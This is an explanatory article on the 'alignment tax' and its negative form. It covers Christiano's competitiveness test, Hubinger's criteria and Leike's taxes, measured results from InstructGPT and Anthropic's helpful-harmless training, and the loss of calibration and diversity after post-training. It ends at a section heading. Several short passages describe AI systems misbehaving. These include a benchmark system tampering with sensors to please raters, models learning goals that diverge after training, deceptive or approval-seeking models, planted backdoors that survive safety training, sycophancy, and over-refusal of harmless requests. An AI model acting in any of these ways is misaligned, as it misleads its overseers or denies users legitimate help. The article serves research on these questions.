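# Negative alignment tax: when safety training makes AI models more useful, and what that does to the competitiveness test

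## What an alignment tax is, and what the competitiveness test was for

An alignment tax is the extra money, effort or time needed to align an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the performance lost by aligning it, compared with a stated alternative that is less aligned. An aligned system, roughly, is one that tries to do what people want of it without doing serious harm. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers worked out much of this vocabulary, describes two extremes. At one, there is no tax, because the aligned system does everything the unaligned one does, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so developers can have an unaligned system or nothing. The entry's editors expect reality to lie in between. This range leaves out the case where the aligned system does better than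 the alternative, which researchers call a negative alignment tax or an alignment bonus.

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The worry about this cost is older than the phrase. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry for *alignment tax* lists Yudkowsky's "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", dated 22 February 2017 (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities). Christiano had already turned the worry into a test for research proposals, in a requirement he published on 6 February 2017.

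### The requirement and the benchmark

Christiano wanted alignment methods to be secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works even under adversarial conditions, and a scalable one keeps working as the underlying learning algorithms grow more powerful. Competitiveness concerns how much one has to give up for safety, since, as Christiano pointed out, anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. His ideal was an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best AI that people could build by any means. Such a system would need little extra data or computation and no special engineering for each new field of use, and its developers could use whatever techniques worked best.

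The precise requirement is about growth. Suppose R is all the resources that go into an AI system, and C is the part spent on alignment, including both research and the overhead of running the system. Christiano would call a strategy successful if C grows more slowly than R, so that C/R falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. If C grew as the square root of R, for instance, a project 100 times larger would need ten times the alignment spending, and alignment's share would fall to a tenth of what it was. A flat 10% surcharge fails this condition because the share stays constant, even though many companies could afford it.

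Christiano set such a strict test partly because no developer can adopt an uncompetitive method alone. If making AI safe also makes it less efficient, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Preventing that takes coordination, such as regulations that force everyone to invest in alignment or that restrict what anyone may deploy. Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, because a country that held back its own AI industry could lose to a less careful one. He thought society would accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of alignment, but that any increase in that loss would make coordination harder.

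The other part was about intellectual honesty. People can tell fairly easily whether a method is plausibly competitive, but they find it very hard to predict how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will be, and it is tempting to assume that a vague future disadvantage will probably be fine. Christiano conceded that the requirement might be impossible to meet, in which case researchers should find out exactly why.

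In March 2018 Christiano made the requirement concrete by describing an "unaligned benchmark", a powerful system that somebody might well build and that an aligned system would have to match. It has three parts, which are trained in parallel. The first part chooses actions, and it learns much as DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go. A search looks ahead through possible moves, and a neural network learns to predict which move the search will find best. The second part is a generative model that predicts what the system will observe after each action. The third is the reward function. People score sequences of actions and predicted observations, picked because the system rates them as promising, and a model is trained by supervised learning to predict those scores.

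Christiano judged that such a system, with very large networks, could plausibly outcompete humans and would be dangerous. The search selects whatever looks good to the people scoring it, and it is often easier to look good by controlling what the sensors show than by improving the world. The networks might also learn goals that agree with the human scores during training and diverge from them later. Christiano hoped to build something nearly as good as this benchmark that would not do anything terrible.

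The reward function comes from human ratings. Training a reinforcement learner to score well on a learned model of human judgement is the core of the method that developers now use to turn language models into assistants. Many of them count this as alignment work, but in 2018 it was part of the unaligned system that aligned AI had to compete with.

### Hubinger's four criteria

Two years later, the requirement became part of a set of four criteria for comparing designs. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, used them in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). He considered all four necessary to any account of how to build such a system with current machine learning. Outer alignment is whether people would like the result if a model really did pursue its training objective. Inner alignment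 is whether training will produce a model that pursues this objective, rather than some other goal that happened to score well during training. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product could do the work people want advanced AI to do.

Hubinger's version is less strict than Christiano's in one respect. A leading team may use part of its lead for safety and still pass, whereas Christiano wanted the relative cost to disappear. Christiano also requires the aligned system to keep up with a rival, while Hubinger requires it to fill certain economic roles, which it might do even if it is clearly worse than the best unsafe system. Two months before Hubinger, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had divided competitiveness into performance,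 cost and date, and defined performance by comparison with competing systems. A tax is also a comparison, so having a low tax is different from passing Hubinger's fourth criterion.

The competitiveness criteria are meant to exclude designs that are safe but useless. The extreme case is what Hubinger calls the "do nothing" proposal, which has no chance of leading directly to a catastrophe, but other people would still build advanced AI. To be worth having, a safe system must lower the overall risk. It might show others how to build safe AI, help with later alignment research, or give its owners a decisive advantage that lets them reduce the danger in some other way, and each of these requires a capable system.

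One of the eleven designs, "microscope AI", shows how the test applies. Developers train a model purely to predict data, look inside it to learn what it has discovered, and leave the decisions to humans. This avoids the dangers of an AI that acts by itself, but it also gives up much of what customers might pay for, such as the many small decisions that no company could afford to hire people to make. Hubinger calls performance competitiveness perhaps the biggest question mark over the proposal.

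In 2020, people usually expected safety to bring some disadvantage, and the test was meant to judge whether that disadvantage was acceptable. Hubinger noted an exception in a footnote about amplification, a family of designs in which a human answers questions with a model's help and the model learns to imitate the answers they produce together. To rule out deception, Hubinger suggested keeping the model "myopic", meaning that it chooses each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's later effects. Without this restriction, a model might give simpler, less useful answers to make the human who consults it easier to predict. Enforcing myopia could therefore also improve competitiveness, which would be a negative alignment tax, though Hubinger didn't use that term.

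Hubinger also saw how the test could mislead. If developers train a model to win human approval, it may come up with bad ideas that sound convincing. The developers will notice the loss of performance if the faults show quickly, but if the faults take a long time to show, the method will look much more competitive than it is.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

Hubinger's designs were mostly unbuilt proposals. Researchers have since measured alignment taxes on language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to be helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

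The next stage is instruction tuning, in which people write examples of instructions with good responses, and supervised training makes the model imitate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. The model produces several responses to the same request, people say which they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

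Developers can use the same training stages both to make a model follow instructions and to make it decline requests for help with a crime. A model that has had only the first kind of training is called a helpful-only model. It assists users and does not refuse requests or try to avoid harm. Both kinds of training are called alignment, which causes much of the confusion about whether there is an alignment tax.

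### Leike's three taxes

In late 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: performance taxes (worse results than an unaligned baseline), development taxes (researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release). These closely resemble Kokotajlo's performance, cost and date.

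For the performance tax, let Z be the pretrained model's score on some capability and Z′ the score of the more aligned model. The tax is the score before minus the score after:

performance tax = Z − Z′

A model that falls from 80 to 76 has a tax of 4 points, and one that rises from 80 to 83 has a tax of −3. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction, but with a suite of general tests rather than a single capability.

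Points on a test are hard to convert into money, so Leike proposed a second measure. Developers can often recover lost performance by letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best attempt. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%. If it always needs two attempts where the unaligned model made one, it uses 200% of the original computation, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, it uses on average 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computation, so the tax is 30%. Leike printed 40%, from multiplying 4 by 10%, but the unaligned model would also have made one of those four attempts. In general, if the aligned model needs n attempts on a fraction p of tasks and one on the rest, the tax is p × (n − 1).

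The compute measure can also be reversed to estimate how much extra computation the *unaligned* model would need to catch up. Leike guessed that most of OpenAI's customers would still prefer InstructGPT, the company's instruction-following version of GPT-3, to a pretrained model of similar size even if the pretrained model got many attempts. Standard tests measure little of this usability advantage.

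In what the post calls a rough guess, Leike put the cost of aligning InstructGPT at 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of the effort did not depend on the model's size. If that held, the same work on a model ten times as expensive would come to 0.5–2%, meeting Christiano's condition of a shrinking share with almost no extra effort. The delay was shrinking too. The full sequence, from collecting prompts to final human evaluations, had taken about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the post OpenAI could get a pretty good model through it in three. Leike doubted the trend would last, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, simple human feedback will no longer be enough, and developers will need new methods whose cost nobody yet knows.

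Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put Christiano's condition into a form that experiments can test. For each kind of risk, Canale takes the effort that a given method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target, and models it as

B = a × N^α

where N is the model's size or some other stand-in for capability. Against a budget that grows in proportion to N, the share for alignment falls towards zero if the exponent α is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. With α = 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times the effort, so the share drops to 40% of what it was. With α = 1.2 the effort grows sixteenfold and the share rises by more than half.

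The first measurements are mildly encouraging. In public data on Pythia, a family of small open models, the computation needed to hold successful attacks under 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. On Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale found exponents of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that the models stated. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them, the estimate was 0.89 and too uncertain to classify. Training quickly removed a planted backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) when the trainers knew the trigger, but general safety training failed to remove it at four of five model sizes. The condition therefore seems to hold for the failures that are easiest to see, though even for these the local exponents rose towards 1 at the largest sizes. Canale also proves that if the total burden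 is a sum of such power laws, measurements on small models underestimate the exponent for large ones, because the fastest-growing term eventually dominates.

How much any of these taxes matters depends on how much competition the developer faces. Where companies sell access to similar models and customers can switch easily, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. Competitive pressure also affects which methods researchers choose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's own alignment, recommends that safety researchers build techniques that fit existing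 training pipelines, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to add and reduces general capability only slightly.

AI systems that do alignment research can bear a higher tax because they don't compete for customers. If this research would otherwise cost 1% of a new system's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which Leike thought developers could afford.

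### Compared with what?

Every version of the tax is a difference between two systems, and writers often leave the second one vague. There are three common choices.

Leike's formula uses the pretrained model as its baseline. Sun and colleagues define their tax the same way, but their experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which were already instruction-tuned. A drop from that baseline doesn't mean the same thing as a drop from a raw text predictor.

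The helpful-only model is the natural baseline for measuring the alignment tax of safety training alone. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) comes close to this comparison. It measures how much usefulness safety training removes on harmless requests in several languages, compared with a model without that training. Without this baseline, a reader could not tell whether a model does badly in a language because of safety training or because it never learned the language well.

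Christiano's requirement compares an aligned system with the most capable system that somebody could build with the same resources and no concern for safety. The fear of a race is based on this comparison.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a developer uses instruction tuning and RLHF to train a pretrained model both to help users and to refuse harmful requests. Users then try the trained model on 100 harmless everyday tasks, and it completes 70.

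| Compared with | Tasks the alternative completes | Tasks the aligned model completes | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| Helpful-only model | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| Strongest rival | 82 | 70 | 12 |

The pretrained model completes only 40 tasks because it so often continues the text of a request instead of carrying it out. The helpful-only model completes 4 more tasks than the aligned one. All 4 are harmless requests that the aligned model declined because they resembled harmful ones, a fault called over-refusal. The rival's developer skipped the safety work and spent the time and money on more training for the tasks. Developers can run the first two models and count the tasks each completes. The rival's 82 is an estimate of what another developer could have built, and that developer would presumably have used RLHF too, since customers like what it produces.

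## InstructGPT: a small model preferred to one a hundred times larger

The founding case for a negative alignment tax is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same training lowered scores on several standard language tests, a loss they called an alignment tax. The experiment therefore supports a negative tax when measured by people's preferences, but a positive one when measured by those tests.

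### Three stages and forty contractors

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages: instruction tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In the first, GPT-3 learned to imitate about 13,000 demonstrations by contractors. For the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The reward model's scores have a definite meaning. If it gives one response a score of r₁ and another a score of r₂, the predicted probability that a labeller will prefer the first is

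P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of 2 points means a predicted preference of 88%. The third stage used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they recognised and handled sensitive material. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. Labellers agreed with one another about which response was better roughly 73% of the time.

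While producing training data, the labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more on most tasks. Putting harmlessness first during training would have raised hard questions about which requests the model should refuse, and Ouyang and colleagues left those for later work.

### What the labellers preferred

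Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). To give GPT-3 a fairer chance, co-authors Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. Even with the best text, which Almeida found, labellers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had gone through the first stage only. The small InstructGPT did better against this baseline than the large GPT-3 did, but they gave no percentage for how often labellers preferred one to the other. Labellers who had produced no training data had much the same preferences. Preferences were also much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which removes the worry that the test prompts favoured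 InstructGPT.

InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3. It made up information 21% of the time when summarising a text or answering questions from it, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the small model in this section's title, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

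InstructGPT's toxicity results seem to reflect instruction-following more than harmlessness. When the models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When they were instructed to be offensive, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.40 on an automatic toxicity measure, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

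InstructGPT's additional training took little computation. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6% as much, and supervised training took 4.9. Leike's higher estimate of the development tax also covered researchers, software and labellers. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

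### The losses, and the two correction terms

The first models to come out of reinforcement learning did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, on French-to-English translation and on choosing the sensible continuation of a story. To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues changed the training objective. In its final form, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

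Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's response and r is the reward model's score. The model gave that response probability π₀(y|x) before reinforcement learning began and now gives it probability π(y|x). In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text. E stands for an average over many examples.

The term with β penalizes drift from the starting model. The reward model was trained on a limited set of responses, and a model that moves far from them may produce text that scores highly but isn't good. With β at 0.02, making a response 100 times more likely than in the starting model lowers the reward by about 0.09 points, so the model can still change a great deal where the gain in reward is large enough.

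The term with γ rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text, as it did in pretraining. OpenAI set γ at 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every customer prompt. This term helped the test scores recover. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger drift penalty on the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value and measuring drift from the original GPT-3, but the test scores didn't recover and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably failed because it applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which leaves the model free to change on other kinds of text.

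The scores below are for the largest models. "Examples" means the prompt included solved examples of the task. The last column gives the share of the drop in score from plain RLHF that mixing in pretraining data recovered.

| Test | Examples | GPT-3 | RLHF without the mix | RLHF with the mix | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a paragraph) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
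| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | All |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (story continuation) | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | More than all |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | More than all |

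Labellers' preferences hardly changed when OpenAI added the mix. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a "low-tax" technique, which fairly describes the table. InstructGPT still had an alignment tax on DROP and translation, and a small negative tax on HellaSwag.

InstructGPT's largest loss is on DROP without examples in the prompt, and some of that loss may come from the form of its answers. A GPT-3 model trained to imitate the contractors' demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, scored 15.8 without examples, nearly as low as InstructGPT. With examples it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. DROP gives points for overlap with a short reference answer such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in sentences can lose points on a correct answer. Examples in the prompt show it the expected form.

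### The same kind of gain with no safety purpose

Google researchers had already found large gains from training a model on instructions, though they weren't trying to make it safe. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wanted a pretrained model to do new tasks without examples in the prompt. They took 62 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation and judging the sentiment of a review, and wrote ten templates for each to turn its entries into instructions. They then trained a 137-billion-parameter model on these instructions and called it FLAN. To check that it had learned something general, they tested it only on kinds of task left out of its training, which meant training a separate copy for each kind.

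FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples. Most of the gain depended on the instructions, since the model did much worse on new tasks when Wei and colleagues trained it on the same tasks without them. Instructions were redundant for tasks that already consisted of finishing a text, and FLAN beat its own pretrained model on only three of seven such tasks. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

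Successors to FLAN also produced small models that beat much larger ones, without any work on safety. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a model called T0 in a similar way, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, expanded the training set to 1,836 tasks. With examples in the prompt, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.4% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while a rival instruction-tuned model 58 times larger scored 47.1%. The two started from different pretrained models, so tuning alone may not explain the gap.

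InstructGPT still differed from FLAN. Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0's. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0-trained model in 79%. Those two models did about as well as GPT-3 with Almeida's opening text, and worse than the version that had only imitated the contractors. Their explanation was that academic datasets consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

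Much of InstructGPT's usefulness therefore came from training on the kinds of requests customers made. Training on the rankings added more, since InstructGPT beat the imitation-only model in 73% of comparisons. Longpre and colleagues left open how much of this progress developers could make without expensive human ratings. Researchers still dispute how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

A company with no interest in safety would have wanted both the customer data and the rankings. InstructGPT's alignment tax was therefore clearly negative only in comparison with a pretrained model, and most of the advantage disappears against the strongest rival. Following instructions is a large part of what alignment means, and alignment researchers developed RLHF, so they deserve credit for a useful method. But that doesn't show that a developer who cares about safety ends up with a better product than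 one who doesn't.

### Ease of use and ability

The preference score mostly measured how easy the models were to use. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike wrote that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out. The training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, so it could teach the model little that was new. The opening-text contest is further evidence, because an hour's search by each of two people raised GPT-3's share of wins against InstructGPT from 15% to 29%.

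OpenAI later tested ability more directly. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Some scores rose and others fell. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on SAT mathematics, for college admissions, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Multiple-choice questions are a good test here because answering them takes hardly any skill at following instructions.

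Post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) has since become much heavier, so the "unlocking" account needed a new test. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a copy after every stage of training. One branch, Think, learned from about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model got 56% right at the first attempt and Think got 93%. But with 16 attempts per problem, every model, including the pretrained one, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. On these fairly easy problems, even heavy post-training mainly made the model reliable at something it could already do.

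Reliability still matters, because a customer who can't tell which of 16 answers is right gets little from having the right one among them. Taking the most common answer improved the pretrained model's score by 24%, which still left it well behind Think's first attempt. Ease of use is also an advantage, and Leike counted it as a negative performance tax. But the headline result doesn't show that alignment made a small model cleverer than a large one.

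Leike conceded a more serious limit in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: the preference result doesn't account for content restrictions and other safety measures, so it misses any tax from over-refusal. InstructGPT had very little of this kind of training. In most cases it followed the user's instruction even if that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation. That makes it close to a helpful-only model. Comparing it with GPT-3 therefore shows how much people gain when a model is trained to help them, but not what they lose when it is also trained to be harmless.

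### Lost calibration

The tests that Ouyang and colleagues used count right answers, so they can miss other damage from post-training, such as poorer calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argued in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that losing calibration is part of the alignment tax. They used a standard measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups.

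Hu and colleagues tested seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on a hard multiple-choice exam. After post-training, accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, never by more than 3 points, but calibration got much worse in all seven. The largest Gemma model's calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48. Since that model answered 48% of the questions correctly, an error of this size is what one would expect if it were about 96% confident in every answer. Its confidence had risen without a matching gain in knowledge. However, the study compared officially released models, which had been trained for many purposes at once, so the figures can't show how much of the damage came from safety training.

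Some of the damage is reversible. Hu and colleagues mixed the weights of each pretrained model with those of its post-trained version, without further training. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a mixture 70% of the way to the post-trained version scored 33.0% on a set of very hard science questions, compared with 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the post-trained one. The mixture's calibration error was 0.065, against 0.320 for the post-trained model. However, toxicity rose as the mixture moved towards the pretrained model.

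Users can also get better confidence estimates by asking the model for them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were much better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words or numbers than when researchers took it from the models' internal probabilities. At least in those models, RLHF had not destroyed the information about what the model was likely to get wrong.

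### Lost diversity

Post-trained models also give more uniform answers. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the Think branch kept 38% of the pretrained model's diversity and the Instruct branch kept 34%. The wording stayed varied, but the content became more alike. On story prompts, 16 samples from the pretrained model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for either post-trained branch. An AI judge nevertheless preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Post-training therefore helps a reader who wants one story, but not one who wants ten different stories.

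Part of this loss is harmless, because wrong answers add to diversity and the model now gives fewer of them. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct solutions. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. They could not separate the effects for questions about contested values, which have no correct answer. On those questions Think lost 78% of its diversity, so it may offer a single view where reasonable people disagree.

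Whether preference training raises or lowers diversity can even depend on how diversity is defined. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reviews a study of open-ended programming in which Shypula and colleagues counted only working programs. By that measure, models trained on human preferences were more diverse than pretrained ones, mainly because more of their programs worked.

According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger models produce less diverse output than smaller ones after post-training, but not before it. Diversity also fell as models fitted their post-training data more closely, which suggests that they were copying the data's lack of diversity. A modified training method reversed that relationship, so the loss may be avoidable.

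Whether any of this lost diversity counts as an alignment tax depends on which training caused it. In Olmo 3, the largest drop came when Think learned to imitate reasoning examples written by just two other AI models, which removed 62% of the original diversity. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% on average, but solved only 50–61% of the GSM8K problems. Developers train on reasoning examples to make models more capable, so a rival with no concern for safety would lose much the same amount of diversity.

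## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant: separating the gain from the cost

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to help people, with very little training to refuse requests, so its results can't show how much learning to refuse makes a model less helpful. In April 2022, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment that could help answer that question. They collected one set of human judgements about helpfulness and another about harmlessness, then trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both. RLHF improved their large models' scores on standard tests, which they called an alignment bonus. But people who rated the models purely on helpfulness preferred those trained on helpfulness data alone.

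### A prompt as a first attempt

Anthropic had started with a much simpler method. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They tried to get that behaviour by putting a 4,600-word text in front of every request. The text consisted of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. This method leaves the model unchanged, so the tax is easy to measure by running the same test with and without the text.

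Askell and colleagues did this with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python functions, the text raised the scores of the two largest models but lowered those of small models, apparently by confusing them. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in the test's formatting had a much larger effect.

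None of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, so playing a polite assistant seems to make a model a little less harmful. Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

### Two sets of judgements

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, moved to a more intensive method. Crowdworkers talked with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn. Workers collecting helpfulness data asked for help with any written task and picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers collecting harmlessness data tried to get the model to do harm, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. In training on this data, the response they hadn't picked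 was treated as the better one.

| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act as if Askell and colleagues' text were always present | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, choosing the best of several attempts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| A series of RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |
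| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

### The alignment bonus

Bai and colleagues trained assistants at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They compared each assistant trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data with its pretrained version, using seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored worse after the training, and Bai and colleagues called these alignment taxes severe. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no solved examples, except on a set of trivia questions. With examples in the prompt, they scored about the same as before. Anthropic did not mix pretraining text into the training, which OpenAI had done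 to protect InstructGPT's scores.

As with InstructGPT, most of the gain seems to have come from making the model easier to use, because RLHF added nothing on average once the pretrained model had solved examples to follow. Bai and colleagues pointed out that a truly helpful model shouldn't need the examples, but theirs still did. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a bit less than half of the gap between scores with no examples and scores with fifty.

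The coding results support the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues applied the usual RLHF, which contained almost no code, to models already trained on Python code. The large models got better at HumanEval, a test of completing Python functions, and kept their advantage even with 100 attempts at each problem. But adding a couple of code examples before the problem helped the original model slightly more than RLHF did, so a developer who only wanted better code could have got the whole gain by prompting.

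It is also unclear how much of the difference between small and large models comes from size. Nearly all the human judgements concerned responses by 52-billion-parameter models. The small models wrote quite different responses, which the reward model had not learned to score, and this may have harmed their training. OpenAI's results don't fit a simple rule about size either, since without the pretraining mix its much larger model got worse on HellaSwag, where Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model improved. Bai and colleagues still reasonably concluded that researchers who study only small models could be misled about alignment taxes.

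### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

The conflict between the two goals is clearest in the preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models. A preference model's accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the response in a pair that counted as better, so guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues trained each model on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other.

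To score below chance, a model must have learned something that is reliably wrong in the new setting. Suppose someone asks for help robbing a bank, and one response gives a plan while the other declines. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data has learned that people like responses that do what they ask, so it picks the plan. A model trained only on harmlessness data picks the evasive response even when someone asks for a cake recipe, because the evasive response was usually the better one in its training data.

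Mixed data lets a model learn both lessons, provided it can tell which one applies. Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model in effect sorts requests into reasonable and harmful ones, then scores the responses by a different standard for each. Larger models may be better at the sorting. To test how much one goal disturbs the other, Bai and colleagues changed the weight of the harmlessness data in training, which minimises

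L = L(helpfulness) + λ × L(harmlessness)

where each L on the right is a penalty for wrong predictions on one kind of data. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest. The average accuracy over both goals was better with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1. A weight of about 2 makes up for the imbalance in the data, which at that stage contained roughly twice as many helpfulness comparisons.

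When Bai and colleagues added judgements of summary quality to the training data, large preference models did as well on both kinds of data as models trained on either alone. So helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because the most helpful response to a request is sometimes harmful, not simply because the model has several things to learn.

### What harmlessness cost the assistant

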